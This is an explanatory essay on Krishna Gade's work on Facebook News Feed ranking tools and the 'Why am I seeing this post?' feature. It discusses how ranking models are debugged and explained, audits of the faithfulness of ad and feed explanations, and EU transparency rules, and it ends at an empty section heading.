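# Krishna Gade on Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" and the case for explainable AI

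## Gade's role at Facebook and why News Feed ranking was hard to explain

Krishna Gade is a software engineer and entrepreneur who managed engineers on Facebook's News Feed from 2016. In 2018 he co-founded Fiddler, a company that sells tools for explaining and monitoring AI models. News Feed, renamed Feed in 2022, is the personalised list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. Machine-learning models rank the posts, and on 31 March 2019 Facebook announced a feature, "Why am I seeing this post?", that shows users some of the reasons for the ranking. Gade traces Fiddler to tools that engineers made for Facebook's own staff, including an early version of this feature. Explainability is the ability to give people a usable account of why a model produced a given output. Gade argues that Facebook needed it and could afford to build it, and that most other companies using AI also need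 it but can't build it alone.

### From Bing to the ranking platform

Gade studied data mining at the University of Minnesota, then worked on search, ranking and the data systems behind them. He told the podcast Datacast that he joined a team of 25 at Microsoft that was building a rival to Google, which became Bing. After five or six years there, he moved to Twitter, where he helped rebuild the search engine and then ran a team that processed tweets as they arrived. At Pinterest he led data engineering, including the system for testing every change on a subset of users first.

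Gade's job at Facebook was to build a "ranking platform" team from nothing. News Feed already had a large group of engineers who built ranking models, which score posts for each user so that the system can put them in order. By Gade's account, these engineers lacked good tools for understanding, monitoring or experimenting with their models. His team served these engineers and started by asking what got in their way. One of the main answers was time, because whenever someone inside Facebook complained about the quality of their feed, an engineer could spend hours working out whether the data, the model or one of its inputs was at fault. The team's first project was a feed debugger, which showed engineers how a story got its score. The team also built infrastructure for setting up experiments and analysing them quickly, and dashboards that showed the results to News Feed's leadership when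 they decided what to launch.

A conference biography from AIM Research describes a larger remit, in which the ranking platform was the infrastructure for ranking the content itself and also powered Facebook Stories and recommendations such as People You May Know. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the interview is more specific about the team's daily work.

Gade was already running his own company, Fiddler, when Facebook announced the public feature in 2019, so whatever he contributed must have come earlier, while the tool was for employees or the public version was still in preparation. Vanian (2021), in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, says he began working on News Feed in 2016, a year in which Facebook faced heavy criticism over propaganda and fake news before the US presidential election. SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna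 Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021) reports that he spent nearly two years at Facebook and that Fiddler had a staff of three in 2018. In Facebook's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019), a product manager, Ramya Sethuraman, and a researcher, Laura Rivera, present the feature.

Accounts of that contribution vary. The biographies accompanying his talks give him the most credit. TWIML's and Data Council's, both titled *Krishna Gade*, say he "led the team that built" the feature, in wording so similar that it probably comes from a single text. Business Insider, which interviewed Gade in late 2019, described him as "part of the team" behind a tool that helped internal teams understand the News Feed algorithm. In AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, Gade himself says he "contributed to tools like" the feature.

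These accounts do not flatly contradict one another. An engineering manager can lead a team, belong to it and contribute to its work at once, and the name "Why am I seeing this?" covers both the employee version and the public one. Given the dates, it is safer to credit Gade with a part in the employee version, although someone who read only the biographies would conclude that his team shipped the public one.

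Most of this story also comes from Gade's recollections in interviews from 2019 onwards, by which time he was selling explainability. His account is still useful because he was there and often gives concrete details. But he has an incentive to overstate how opaque the models were and how much the tools helped, so it helps to check his description of the models against what Facebook has published.

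### How News Feed put posts in order

*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) is the public description closest to Gade's time at Facebook. In it, Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, named four elements: the inventory of available stories, the signals that can inform a decision, the predictions about what a user will do, and a relevancy score for each story. Facebook (2021) later explained the mathematics on its engineering blog. That post appeared at least two years after Gade had left, so the system it describes may differ in detail from the one he knew, and the post is now dated too.

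The system first gathered candidates, which were the posts that a user's friends, groups and Pages had shared since the last login, along with older posts that the user had never reached and posts that had since set off a conversation among friends. Each person had more than a thousand candidates a day on average. A lightweight model cut these to about 500 so that larger, slower models had fewer posts to score.

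For each remaining post, neural networks estimated the probability of several actions: that this user would like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Their inputs included the type of post, its age and the user's past dealings with its author. The system then combined the predictions into one number:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Each probability is for one action, and each weight sets how much that action counts. To help set the weights, Facebook surveyed people about which interactions they found meaningful. The weights could also differ between users, because some people show interest by liking and others by commenting. The system then sorted the posts by score and made a last pass for variety, so that a user would not see several videos in a row.

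The weights can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Post B has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 and ranks first, even though the user is half as likely to like it. If Facebook lowered the comment weight to 2.5, the posts would tie at 0.225, and with any smaller weight post A would rank first.

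This part of ranking is easy to explain. Anyone who can see the numbers can tell that post B won because of its comment prediction, which supplied 0.25 of its score of 0.35, and because somebody decided that a comment is worth five likes. It is harder to explain why the model gave post B a 5 per cent chance of a comment and post A only 1 per cent, because the formula takes those probabilities from a neural network.

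Meta, Facebook's parent company, still describes the same basic process. In *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Meta says the system gathers posts, narrows them to about 500, makes predictions, calculates a relevance score and sorts them. Besides likes and comments, the system predicts how likely a user is to scroll past a post, open the list of people who reacted to it, or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long the user will then stay away. In a companion page on Feed ranking, Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals. In October 2026, Meta launched Your Algorithm, a set of AI-powered controls that give users a more direct way to influence their Feed and Reels recommendations, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

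### From logistic regression to embeddings

Gade told Datacast that News Feed ranking became harder to explain as its models grew more complex. In 2012 it ran on a simple logistic regression, he said, and within four years it had moved to ensembles of large models and complex deep learning.

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An engineer can read the effect of each input directly from its coefficient. If the input "the author is a close friend" had a coefficient of 0.7, close friendship would roughly double the odds of a like (e to the power of 0.7 is about 2) for every user and every post. An ensemble combines the outputs of many models, so it has no single list of coefficients. In a deep neural network, each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it. The effect of close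 friendship may then depend on the hour, the type of post and hundreds of other things, and no single number in the network represents it.

Gade joined Facebook in 2016, so he cannot have seen the 2012 part of this history at first hand. Other sources give some support for the later part. In March 2017, during or close to Gade's time there, Facebook applied to patent a neural network that predicts how likely a user is to interact with the items in a feed (Ding, Li and Xiong, 2021, *Multi-task neutral network for feed ranking*). The application proves only that engineers had designed such a network, and many patented inventions never reach a product. But in 2021 Facebook described using multitask neural networks to score every post, which fits Gade's outline well.

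The models became harder to interpret gradually, though, and the older ones were not always clear. Gade told AIM Research that even with Bing's two-layer networks, it was not straightforward to see how a page got its score. A logistic regression is not always as clear as the example above, either. With thousands of overlapping inputs, it can divide weight almost arbitrarily between two that carry nearly the same information.

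Gade discussed one component of these models, the embedding, in a thread in October 2021. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a post, a Page or a person. The model learns these numbers during training, adjusting them so that things that behave alike end up with similar lists. Two users who react to the same sort of post will have similar embeddings, even if they live far apart and have no friends in common.

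Embeddings work well as inputs but are hard to explain. Anybody can check a reason like "You often comment on this person's photos", but not one like "The 41st number in your embedding is high", because nobody chose what that number should mean and it may not mean anything on its own. For example, Meta's current list of signals for predicting whether a user will click "Show more" includes "an embedding to represent the viewer" alongside plain counts of posts and clicks. Naming that embedding in an explanation would tell the user very little, because it represents the viewer as a whole.

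The models have kept growing since Gade left. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a move from embedding-based recommendation models to models that process a user's engagement history as a sequence, and most recently, for advertisements, to models on the scale of large language models. The comparison refers only to size. In Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* (March 2026), Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, treats using language models themselves for ranking as a bet on the future.

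### Three meanings of "opaque"

Gade calls systems like News Feed black boxes because, as he told Vanian, it is "very difficult to understand how it's making those predictions". People can see such a model's inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow how it gets from one to the other. Because this difficulty comes from the model's complexity, it would remain even if Facebook published all its code.

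Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Facebook's 2021 post gives the scoring formula but not the values of the weights. Meta now publishes categories that cover the vast majority of the signals in Feed ranking, but it deliberately says less about the signals that identify problematic posts, so that people cannot use the list to evade them. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended this in 2023 in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, arguing that "there's a limit to what we can disclose safely". The argument is reasonable for spam but harder to apply to the weight given to a comment. Secrecy is also unrelated to the model's depth, since a logistic regression with six inputs would be just as opaque to users if the company kept the coefficients secret.

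A feed can also be hard to trace because several models produce it together, even if each model is simple. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, stress that ranking is "not just one single algorithm" but layers of models and rankings, each of which narrows the set of posts for the next. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* adds that one AI system ranks posts from friends, Pages and groups, another ranks recommended posts, and Feed combines both with advertisements.

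Gade's examples raise different problems. "Why am I seeing this story in my feed?" is partly a question about complexity, since the answer depends on the network's predictions, and partly about which of many systems put the story there. "Why is this news story going viral?" cannot be answered from any one user's score, because a story spreads through the scores and reactions of many people, each of which affects the next. SiliconANGLE also quotes Gade on whether a story is real or fake news. Even a complete account of a ranking model could not settle that, because it is a question about the story.

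Secrecy is hardly a factor in Gade's examples, because the people in them worked at Facebook, and the engineers among them built the models. For an ordinary user, what the company chooses to reveal may matter more than how many layers the network has.

Engineers also lost hours to debugging. The causes Gade lists include a stale model that was still running, a badly configured experiment and bad data. Even a simple model can have all of these problems. To find them, an engineer needs a record of which model, experiment and data went into a score, and often doesn't need a theory of what the network has learned.

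## Finding faults in the ranking models: explanation for engineers

Every Facebook employee was also a News Feed user, so the ranking engineers received complaints from all over the company. For each complaint, they had to find the fault before choosing a repair. Retraining a model won't fix a broken data source, for example, and an engineer who guessed wrong could waste a day.

### The feed debugger

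Gade told Datacast that the feed debugger began as an intern's project and grew into the work of a big team dedicated to feed quality. It could expose stale models, misconfigured experiments and bad data, and show which inputs had raised or lowered a particular story's score.

Only the last of these functions explains the model. Gade says that fixing the real bugs among the complaints had a significant impact on feed quality, but he gave Datacast no figures.

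Fiddler's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade* quotes Gade as saying that if an executive asked why they were seeing an advertisement, his team couldn't answer, "or at least, not quickly enough". That qualification may mean that engineers could already find many of these faults, and that the new tools mainly helped them do it faster.

### From an alert to a slice

A complaint can reveal a fault that someone notices in their own feed, but no single user would notice a 2 per cent fall in likes across Facebook, so engineers relied on automatic alerts for that. In a thread in February 2021, Gade described the routine for the engineer on call. When an alert showed that likes or comments were down, the engineer confirmed the drop in Unidash, Facebook's internal dashboard tool. The engineer then used a database called Scuba to split the logs of the model's predictions into groups,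 such as countries or versions of the app, to see which group had changed. Finally, the engineer repaired the fault or asked for the model to be retrained.

*Scuba* (Abraham, Allen and colleagues, 2013) describes a database that held about 70 terabytes of compressed data in the memory of hundreds of servers. An event on Facebook usually became searchable within a minute, and queries took less than a second. In Facebook's older systems, data typically arrived a day late and a query took minutes. Scuba could also plot a measure alongside its values from a week earlier, which keeps engineers from mistaking the usual Sunday drop in activity for a fault.

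Scuba's designers gave up some features to get this speed. It can filter rows, group them and calculate totals or averages, but it can't join two tables, so engineers who wanted to split predictions by country had to log the country with each prediction. Many tables also held only a sample of events, often between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, and Scuba scaled up the totals to match. Sampling has little effect on a count of likes in a large country. But if News Feed engineers sampled their logs this heavily, the one story an employee had complained about would almost certainly be missing, which is a good reason to have a feed debugger as well.

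Scuba remained in use after Gade left Facebook. *Meta's Next-generation Realtime Monitoring and Analytics Platform* (Harizopoulos, Hopper and colleagues, 2022) reports that thousands of people used it every day, on tens of thousands of datasets.

### An example with falling likes

Suppose that daily likes fall from 100 million to 98 million. An engineer splits the total by country and finds that likes in one country fell from 10 million to 8 million, while the rest of the world stayed at 90 million. The overall 2 per cent drop comes entirely from a 20 per cent drop in that country. According to Abraham and colleagues, Facebook's advertising team used a similar method to trace a fall in revenue to a particular country, type of ad or cluster of servers.

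The slice also helps to rule out a false alarm. The older version of Scuba ignored servers that were slow to reply, and Harizopoulos and colleagues say that a query typically covered at least 98 to 99 per cent of the data. A total could therefore be 1 or 2 per cent low when nothing was wrong with News Feed. But Scuba spread its rows across servers at random, so a missing server would lower every country's count by a similar proportion and would not explain a 20 per cent drop in only one country.

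The engineer now knows where the fault is but not what caused it. A national holiday or a bad release of the app could have the same effect. Suppose the engineer opens several stories from that country in a per-story view like the feed debugger. One input, the number of times the user has liked this author's posts, is stuck at zero, even for close friends. With the true count, the model would give one of these stories a 10 per cent chance of a like, but with zero it gives 4 per cent. Posts from close friends have therefore been ranked lower, and people are liking fewer of the posts that replaced them. The engineer can now trace that input back through its data pipeline, the programs that collect and prepare it, to the step that broke.

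Retraining the model before repairing the pipeline could make things worse, because the new model would learn from the zeros. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes how this happens in Meta's advertising models, which learn continuously from users' reactions. One corrupted input changes which items people see. Their reactions to those items become the next training data and damage the model itself. Returning to an older version of the model is quicker, but its predictions can also get worse over time (Meta, 2023).

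Gade also raised the problem of frequent retraining in the thread. Facebook retrained some models every few hours, so by the time an engineer looked into a bad prediction, a newer model could have replaced the one that made it. The newer model might score the same story differently, and the fault might seem to have gone away. The engineer needs a record of the model's version, inputs and output, made at the time of the prediction.

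Engineers also used Scuba to compare models in A/B tests, in which one group of users gets the current model and another gets a candidate to replace it. Slicing the results can show that the candidate does better overall but worse in one country, though it doesn't show why.

### What monitoring can find without explanation

Gade's experience at Facebook convinced him that companies need to be able to explain their models, but he also said that most faults came from data pipelines. Researchers at Facebook (2021) agreed that shifts in a model's inputs, caused by corrupted data, are "a typical root cause" of worsening performance. This weakens the argument for explanation as a debugging tool, because monitoring alone can catch many pipeline faults.

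Monitoring means tracking a model's inputs, outputs and performance, and raising an alert when they change. In the example, suppose the broken input is normally zero for 5 per cent of stories, and the affected country supplies a tenth of all stories. When the pipeline breaks, the share of zeros rises to 100 per cent in that country and from 5 to 14.5 per cent overall. An alert on that share would detect the fault, perhaps before anyone noticed the missing likes. It would work equally well for a logistic regression or a deep network, because it depends only on the model's inputs.

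When Gade described Fiddler's product to Datacast, he listed monitoring, root-cause analysis (finding the slices of data where a model does badly) and explainability as separate parts. The routine in his thread uses monitoring and root-cause analysis, and engineers can complete it without explainability.

Explanation is more useful when monitoring flags too many inputs as possible causes of a problem. A large ranking model can have thousands of inputs, and a public holiday may shift hundreds of them at once even though nothing is broken. An explanation can indicate which of the shifted inputs changed the predictions.

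Some faults don't show up in any total. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. One described a recommender that linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. The system matched articles by their content, so it could make this link without malfunctioning. Editors thought the link might be inappropriate, and the team found that reviewing recommendations in a visual tool helped it spot such pairings. To prevent them, engineers have to know how the recommender measures similarity.

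### Using explanations to narrow the search

The best evidence that explanation helps with pipeline faults comes from the advertising models that Vishnampet and colleagues studied. After an alert, their method calculates each input's importance by replacing that input alone with a fixed default value and measuring how far the prediction moves. It does this for 10,000 examples from before the fault and 10,000 from during it, then ranks the inputs by how much their importance has changed. An engineer then investigates the top 30.

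They tested this on 11 faults, ten simulated and one based on a real case, with 22 corrupted inputs in total. The top 30 included 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), with at least one for every fault. Another method, which needs less computation, looks for changes in the correlation between each input and the prediction. They give its results for only ten of the faults, where it found 7 of 20 corrupted inputs (35 per cent) and missed every one in five cases. On the same ten faults, the importance method found 13. Correlation did better on one fault, finding all three corrupted inputs where the importance method found one.

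This is a clear advantage, but the test was small and the researchers introduced most of the faults themselves. They also measured whether the corrupted inputs reached the shortlist, not how much sooner an engineer fixed the fault. The method takes a lot of computation, since a model with about 1,000 inputs has to run roughly 20 million times for one comparison. When the researchers tried it as an alarm, its precision was low because corrupted inputs were hard to distinguish from other kinds of drift. It was more useful once something else had raised the alert.

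HawkEye, Meta's internal debugging toolkit, uses the same kind of calculation as one step in a longer search. The search resembles the one in Gade's thread but is more automated. HawkEye first looks for the model behind a drop in a product's figures, then the version of that model, then the inputs responsible, and finally the data those inputs came from. It can also compare a model's internal weights with those of earlier, stable versions, which helps to distinguish model faults from data faults. By Meta's own account, HawkEye cut debugging time by an order of magnitude over two years. That figure covers the whole toolkit, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from explanation. By July 2024, according to Meta (2024), HawkEye covered more than 80 per cent of the machine-learning components used for advertisements.

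### When engineers interpret the explanations themselves

Explanations can also make engineers less careful. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 119 people who had machine learning experience. All answered questions about a dataset of Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who survived. A control group had no explanation tools, two groups had static charts showing how the inputs affected predictions, and two had interactive tools.

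The people with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. The interactive tools didn't solve the problem, and people found them harder work. Kaur and colleagues think people settled for the first plausible answer. In their example, raising one first-class passenger's age from 37 to 70 wouldn't change the prediction from survival to death, but someone could easily assume it would after seeing a chart that shows older passengers were less likely to survive.

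The risk seems relevant to debugging a feed, although nobody in this experiment was repairing a live system, and the Titanic data has a handful of inputs while a ranking model has thousands. An engineer who sees one input lowering a story's score may stop looking, although that input could be correct and the fault elsewhere. Meta's shortlist partly guards against this, because the engineer still has to check the pipeline.

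Experience may change how people use such tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 23 data scientists the same Titanic data and SHAP, a tool that divides a prediction among its inputs. The 11 novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions about the data and model correctly, and the 12 experts 74.2 per cent. With so few people and such widely spread scores, the gap may be due to chance. The study also had no group without SHAP. The differences in behaviour are more informative. Novices studied the charts thoroughly and risked relying on them too much, while experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. An on-call engineer who has already narrowed a fault to one country is working more like the experts.

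Explanations may also be less helpful when the model is wrong, which is when a debugger needs them most. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts looked for a model's mistakes using similar examples as explanations. They rated these explanations about 4.4 on average when the model was right and about 3.2 when it was wrong. These ratings are opinions, and engineers might judge the explanations differently.

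Outside the largest companies, engineers seem to manage without such tools. None of the nine organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied explicitly reported using explainability algorithms. Their engineers mostly debugged by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking their recommendations. Eight of the 15 interviewees named data or infrastructure as a main difficulty, though some meant old systems or privacy rules rather than faults.

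A fairer test would measure whether explanations lead to better repairs. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward. The paper cites an encouraging earlier study in which researchers hid the position of a game-playing agent's own ship from it, a fault much like an input stuck at zero. With explanations, the share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark in which tools that scored well when tested alone often failed to help an AI agent investigate a model.

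In their proposed test, an AI coding agent tries to repair a deliberately broken program, with either one explanation method or none. The score is how well the repaired program performs. They had not yet run the test when they published the design in August 2026.

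## "Why am I seeing this post?": explanation for employees and users

Gade's team made the feed debugger for engineers, but Facebook also had a simpler tool for all its employees, called "Why am I seeing this?". Gade told Datacast that employees could use it to see why a story appeared in their own feed. If they disagreed with the choice, they could file a ticket with the feed quality team.

The explanation probably made the tickets more useful. Suppose an employee keeps seeing posts from a cycling group, and the tool gives the employee's frequent comments there as the reason. If the employee hasn't commented in the group for two years, they can report in the ticket that an input is out of date. Without the tool, they could only report seeing too many cycling posts.

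According to Gade, this process improved feed quality "for a period of time". He gives no figure for the improvement and doesn't say how long it lasted or why it ended. It may have ended because employees reported the most obvious faults first, or because newer models introduced new ones. Facebook's employees were also not typical users, so changes that improved their feeds may have helped other users less.

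### The public feature

The public feature sat in the drop-down menu at the top right of each post. As Sethuraman explained in *Why Am I Seeing This?* (2019), it first showed the user's connection to the post, such as a friend, a Group they had joined or a Page they followed. It then listed the information that "generally has the largest influence" on the order of posts, in three categories:

- how often the user interacted with posts from particular people, Pages or Groups
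- how often the user interacted with a particular type of post, such as videos, photos or links
- how popular the posts shared by the people, Pages and Groups they followed were

Facebook illustrated each category with examples of interactions that counted towards it. Shortcuts to controls, including See First, Unfollow, News Feed Preferences and privacy settings, appeared below these. Sethuraman, who presented the feature with the researcher Laura Rivera, wrote that people in Facebook's user research had found that transparency wasn't enough without controls. The announcement doesn't include the number of participants or the questions Facebook asked them.

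Facebook was under political pressure at the time. TechCentral noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called that weekend for governments to play a more active role in regulating the internet, and that Facebook was tightening its checks on advertisers before the European elections in May.

The announcement mentions no equivalent for users of the employees' tickets. Users could unfollow the source of an unwelcome post, but they couldn't ask anyone at Facebook to investigate why the model had ranked it highly. One likely reason is the number of users. If Facebook had a billion users and one in a thousand filed a ticket each day, the feed quality team would receive a million tickets a day.

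### Posts, advertisements and the claim to be first

Gade tells anecdotes about posts and advertisements, and Vanian says Facebook's tools cover both. But explaining an advertisement is a different task, because another company helped decide who would see it.

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri et al., 2018) divides Facebook's advertising process into three steps. Facebook infers attributes of each user, such as an interest in electronic music. An advertiser chooses the attributes of the people it wants to reach. Facebook then runs an auction to decide which advertisements each person sees. "Why am I seeing this ad?" mainly explained the advertiser's choice. It could show a user that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, but not why Acer's advertisement won the auction.

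Facebook launched its ad explanations in 2014, about two years before Gade arrived, and offered them to the public rather than only to employees. This seems to conflict with his statement to Datacast that "Why am I seeing this?" was "the industry's first high-scale explainability tool". Gade could reply that the ad explanations described an advertiser's decision, not a model's, but that wouldn't account for film and product recommendations, which *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* counts among the first machine-learning systems to come with explanations.

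Facebook's own claim was narrower than Gade's. It said in 2019 that this was the first time it had built information about how ranking works directly into its app. Facebook may also have been the first large social network to explain the ranking of ordinary posts to its users, but even that is much less than Gade claimed.

### Is the explanation faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the model's score. It is understandable if users can follow it and better predict what their feed will show them. It is useful for changing the outcome if users can act on it to get a different feed. These standards can conflict. For example, a list of every input to a ranking model might be faithful but too long for anyone to read.

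Facebook's wording gives reason to doubt that the public feature was fully faithful. The categories covered the factors that *generally* had the most influence, which may not be the ones that decided a particular post's rank. In the earlier example of posts A and B, B ranked first because the model predicted a comment and Facebook gave a comment the same weight as five likes. The public feature might have shown that the user often interacted with B's author, but that could also be true of A's author. Facebook didn't mention predictions or weights in the announcement.

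Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how the model scored the post. They can check ad explanations by buying ads themselves, as Andreou and colleagues did. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly co-workers and family, to install a browser extension that collected 26,173 ads with their explanations. They then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at these participants, and 96 of the campaigns reached at least one of them. Since the researchers had chosen the targeting, they knew what a correct explanation would contain.

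In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three specific attributes, but Facebook's explanations only ever showed one. When two attributes were of the same type, the explanation always showed the more common one. For example, the explanation for an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games.

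An advertiser could exploit this to hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that nearly everybody shares, such as using Facebook on a phone. Facebook said it aimed to catch malicious advertisers when it reviewed ads before publication, Quartz reported.

Some explanations were also misleading. The researchers ran 65 campaigns without choosing a location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might be looking for people in the user's area. They suspected that Facebook was filling in the user's current location automatically, and they did not think the company meant to deceive anyone.

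These results describe an older version of the ad tool. In 2019 Facebook added details such as when an advertiser had uploaded a customer list. The study also came out before the public feature for posts, so it can't show whether that feature's explanations were faithful. But the study shows that a clear explanation can omit the attribute that narrowed the audience most.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, partly got round the problem for recommended content by setting up automated TikTok accounts and comparing TikTok's explanations with what the accounts had done. One account never commented, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account. Other reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were generic and always appeared.

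This method can only detect explanations that contradict an account's behaviour. If the account had written some comments, the same explanation would have passed, even if those comments had no effect on the score. The share of unfaithful explanations could therefore be higher than the audit detected.

Meta could run a better test on its own posts by replacing the activity named in an explanation with a default value, as its engineers already do to find corrupted inputs. If the post's score barely changed, that activity wasn't the reason for its rank.

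### Can users understand it?

Many people once did not know that an algorithm curated their News Feed. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites an earlier study in which more than half of 40 participants were unaware of it.

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment that compared ways of explaining the News Feed algorithm. Every explanation made people more aware of how the system worked and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the system's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent. Facebook's employees had to make much the same judgement before filing a ticket. The experiment predates the public feature, so its results apply to that feature only indirectly.

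Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted brief, non-technical reasons, especially for annoying recommendations that kept coming back. The three categories are both brief and non-technical, but *The Ranking Effect* concludes from early research on News Feed that explanations brought limited benefits, partly because they were too generic. The three categories are likely to have the same weakness because they have to cover every post.

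In the more recent *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge example explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, including the current style of explanation. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more highly, and this knowledge made more difference than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms work. The ratings show that the explanations seemed clear, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a test of whether people could predict what a feed would show next.

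Popowski et al. (2026) propose a theory of when people can make such predictions. The concept behind the ranking must come readily to mind, it must form a single idea, and the algorithm must apply it much as a person would. "Posts from close friends first" could meet all three conditions. Meta's Feed uses many prediction models, so its ranking would be hard to capture in a single idea. If the theory is right, rewording the explanations won't make Feed predictable, because the difficulty comes from the ranking itself.

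### Can users change what they see?

The public feature looks strongest by this standard, because a user who unfollows a Page should stop getting its posts as a follower. The three categories are harder to act on. Users can't make a post less popular, and someone who wants fewer videos has to guess how many to skip and for how long before the ranking changes.

Vague explanations make this harder. Facebook's Ad Preferences page listed the interests Facebook had inferred about each user and gave reasons for them. Andreou and colleagues found that 97 per cent of these reasons were imprecise. For example, Facebook would attribute an interest to a liked Page or a clicked advertisement without naming it, so users couldn't tell which action to undo.

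In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 labels, explanations and controls in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. Of these, 114 concerned recommendation or ranking. Only 9 per cent of those 114 appeared alongside the content, while 58 per cent were in menus. About 7 per cent gave users a history, log or similar record to check, and 2 per cent offered a way to dispute the decision. By this measure, users rarely have anything like the employees' tickets. Guo and Wei did not test whether the explanations were accurate.

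They also found that 86 per cent of the items that let users take an action didn't state its consequences, such as how long the effect would last. An audit of TikTok suggests why users would want to know how long it lasts. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to see less of a topic, although TikTok had buried the option in its interface. Once accounts stopped marking videos, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. The effect of unfollowing a Facebook Page should last longer, but Facebook can still recommend similar posts from elsewhere.

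### What Meta offers and what EU law requires

By June 2023, "Why Am I Seeing This?" covered all ads on Facebook and Instagram but only some Feed content. That month, Clegg announced that Meta was extending it to Instagram's Explore page and to Reels, the short videos on both services. Meta also published 22 system cards, which describe in plain language how its AI systems rank content. Clegg pointed users to controls such as "Show more, Show less" and to Facebook's Feeds tab, where they could see posts in chronological order. Since October 2026, Facebook users have also had the "Your Algorithm" controls.

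Clegg says the explanations show how a user's previous activity "may have informed" the models. This cautious wording leaves open the possibility that the activity had no effect on a particular post.

Two months after Clegg's announcement, the European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

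Article 27 requires Meta to describe its recommender system as a whole, but not to explain each post separately. Facebook's explanations of individual posts therefore go beyond what the article requires. The Act is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires platforms to give people easy access, from the advertisement itself, to the main reasons they are seeing it.

Some researchers want platforms to give more specific reasons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) suggests telling users, for example, that they liked 20 sports videos among the last 50 they saw. But the same study found that only 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos in a user's timeline followed the user's known interests. TikTok may have recommended many of the others to find out whether the user would like them, and a faithful explanation of those recommendations would have to say so.

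### From explanation to trust

Gade connects his work at Facebook with the distrust that followed the 2016 US election. Some research supports the idea that explanations can increase trust. *How Much Information?* (2016) reports a field experiment on peer assessment in which an algorithm helped produce people's grades. People who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Ramon and Vermeire (2021) also cite research in which explanations made people less averse to recommender systems and more willing to accept personalised advertisements.

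A person with a disappointing grade wants to know where it came from, and an explanation can tell them. But many of Facebook's critics after the election objected to what the company was spreading. Suppose a user learns that they saw a false story because they often comment on posts from the Page that shared it. The explanation might be faithful, clear and even useful, but the user would still have good reason to distrust Facebook for promoting the story.

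A false explanation can also increase trust. If TikTok tells someone who never comments, "You commented on similar videos," and they misremember and feel reassured, they trust TikTok more. User acceptance is therefore a poor measure of an explanation unless someone has also checked whether the explanation is faithful.

In his 2021 article for Fortune, Vanian compared companies that buy explanation tools to companies that buy cybersecurity tools and then ignore the alerts. He pointed out that disinformation still plagued Facebook despite its advanced technology. Gade replied that these were "product problems, community problems, and policy problems" and added, "It's beyond technology."

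His reply concedes more than Vanian's comparison does, because an ignored alert at least identifies a fault. A model that ranks a false story highly may be working as its engineers intended, if it correctly predicts that many people will comment. The feed debugger could show an engineer that the expected comments had raised the story's score, but Facebook's managers would still have to decide whether to value comments less, rank false stories lower or leave the feed as it was.

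## From Facebook's tools to Fiddler: the argument for explainability as a product

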